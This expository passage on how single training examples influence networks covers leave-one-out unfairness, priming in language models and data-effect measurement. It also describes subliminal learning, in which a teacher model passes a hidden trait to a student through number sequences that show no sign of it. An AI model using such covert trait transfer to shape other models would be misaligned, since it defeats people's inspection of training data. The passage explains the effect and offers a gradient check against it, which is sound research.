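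A training example's effect on predictions about other people can matter in its own right. Black and Fredrikson (2021), in *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, studied how often including one person's record in the training data changes the decision about someone else. They found such changes in deep networks even when the networks generalised well. Two techniques for making networks robust, adversarial training and randomised smoothing, had opposite effects on this kind of unfairness. A changed decision doesn't show that the added record contained relevant information, since a small, meaningless change to training can also change predictions, but the decision is equally arbitrary for the person affected either way.

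### New text in a language model

In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) measured how far the effect of one new text spreads in a language model. They wrote 1,320 texts that use certain keywords in surprising settings, inserted one text at a time into continued training, and tested the model on other prompts. A text that gives something an unexpected colour, such as vermilion, can make the model more likely to say "vermilion" when asked the colour of something else. They call this priming.

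The priming score is the keyword's probability on such prompts after training, divided by its probability before. If the probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the score is 100. The best predictor of priming was the probability the model assigned to the keyword in the new text before training on it. Keywords with a probability below about 1 in 1,000 tended to cause much more priming. This pattern held in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, and training on a text three times was enough to produce it.

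The size of the first gradient is unlikely to explain this threshold. In a language model, the derivative of the loss with respect to the correct token's score has size 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. This size is nearly the same for a token with probability 0.01 (0.99) as for one with probability 0.0001 (0.9999). But the less likely token needs more training steps, and the later steps may do more to change the model's response to other prompts.

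Sun and colleagues also found that they could reduce priming by 50–95%, while the model still learned the text, either by rewriting the text to lead up to the surprising word more gradually or by discarding the largest weight updates. A network may be able to learn a new text through the smaller updates, while the largest ones cause much of the priming. Stoehr and colleagues' success in erasing paragraphs through the weights with the largest gradients seems at odds with this, but erasing a text that training has repeated many times is a different task from learning a new one.

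### When the example shows no sign of its effect

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that training data can pass on a trait that doesn't appear in the text, so a reader could not have predicted the effect from the data. They gave a language model, the teacher, a trait such as a love of owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. After filtering the sequences, they fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on about 10,000 of them. The student's preference for owls rose from about 12% to over 60%. The transfer generally failed when the teacher and student came from different base models.

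The inner product explains why a shared initialisation matters. Let the student have weights θ₀ and the teacher θ₀ + εΔ, where Δ is the direction of the teacher's training and ε is small. Consider a single output whose gradient at θ₀ is J. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about ε(J·Δ). If the student takes one step to reduce half the squared difference, its weights move by

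ηε(J·Δ)·J.

The inner product of this movement with Δ is ηε(J·Δ)², which is never negative. So imitating the teacher on any input moves the student in the teacher's direction, or at worst at right angles to it. For Δ = (1, 0) and J = (0.6, 0.8), the inner product is 0.36ηε. If the student starts from other weights, its gradient is no longer the J that produced the teacher's difference in output, so the inner product is no longer a square and can be negative. Cloud and colleagues prove a general version of this guarantee, for students that share the teacher's starting weights and take one small step.

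The movement from a single short sequence would be tiny, and the experiment used thousands. Still, the result shows that reading the data isn't enough to judge the effect of a change, because two number sequences can look equally meaningless and have gradients that point in different directions. The source of a replacement text therefore matters in a twin experiment. If a fine-tuned copy of the same model wrote it, the replacement may carry some of that copy's training along with its visible content. Text from an unrelated model or a person is safer. Computing the inner product of the replacement's gradient and the gradient on a test of the trait gives a rough check before training.

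### One exposure, repeated exposures and similar examples

An example seen once, the same example seen many times and a group of similar examples can have quite different effects. At first, the effects of repeated or similar examples add up. If ten examples in a batch have the same gradient, they move the weights ten times as far as one of them would. Later, one copy can substitute for another. If the linear model above were trained on two copies of the new example, removing one would not change the final weights, but removing both would undo the whole change.

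Harutyunyan and colleagues saw the same thing when they removed many examples from a set of MNIST digits. Removing the examples that scored lowest for unique information hardly changed the test error, especially when they recalculated the scores after each round of removals. But once they had removed more than 80% of the data this way, accuracy was worse than after removing the same number of the most informative examples. Typical examples had low scores because each had many substitutes, but together they provided most of the information the network needed.

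A twin pair with one changed example can therefore show almost no difference, even if the example belongs to a group that shapes the network's behaviour. To test for this, a researcher can change the whole group in one twin or vary the number of copies. If the difference appears only when the last copy is removed, the copies were substitutes for one another. If it grows steadily with each copy removed, as it would early in training, each copy added to the effect.
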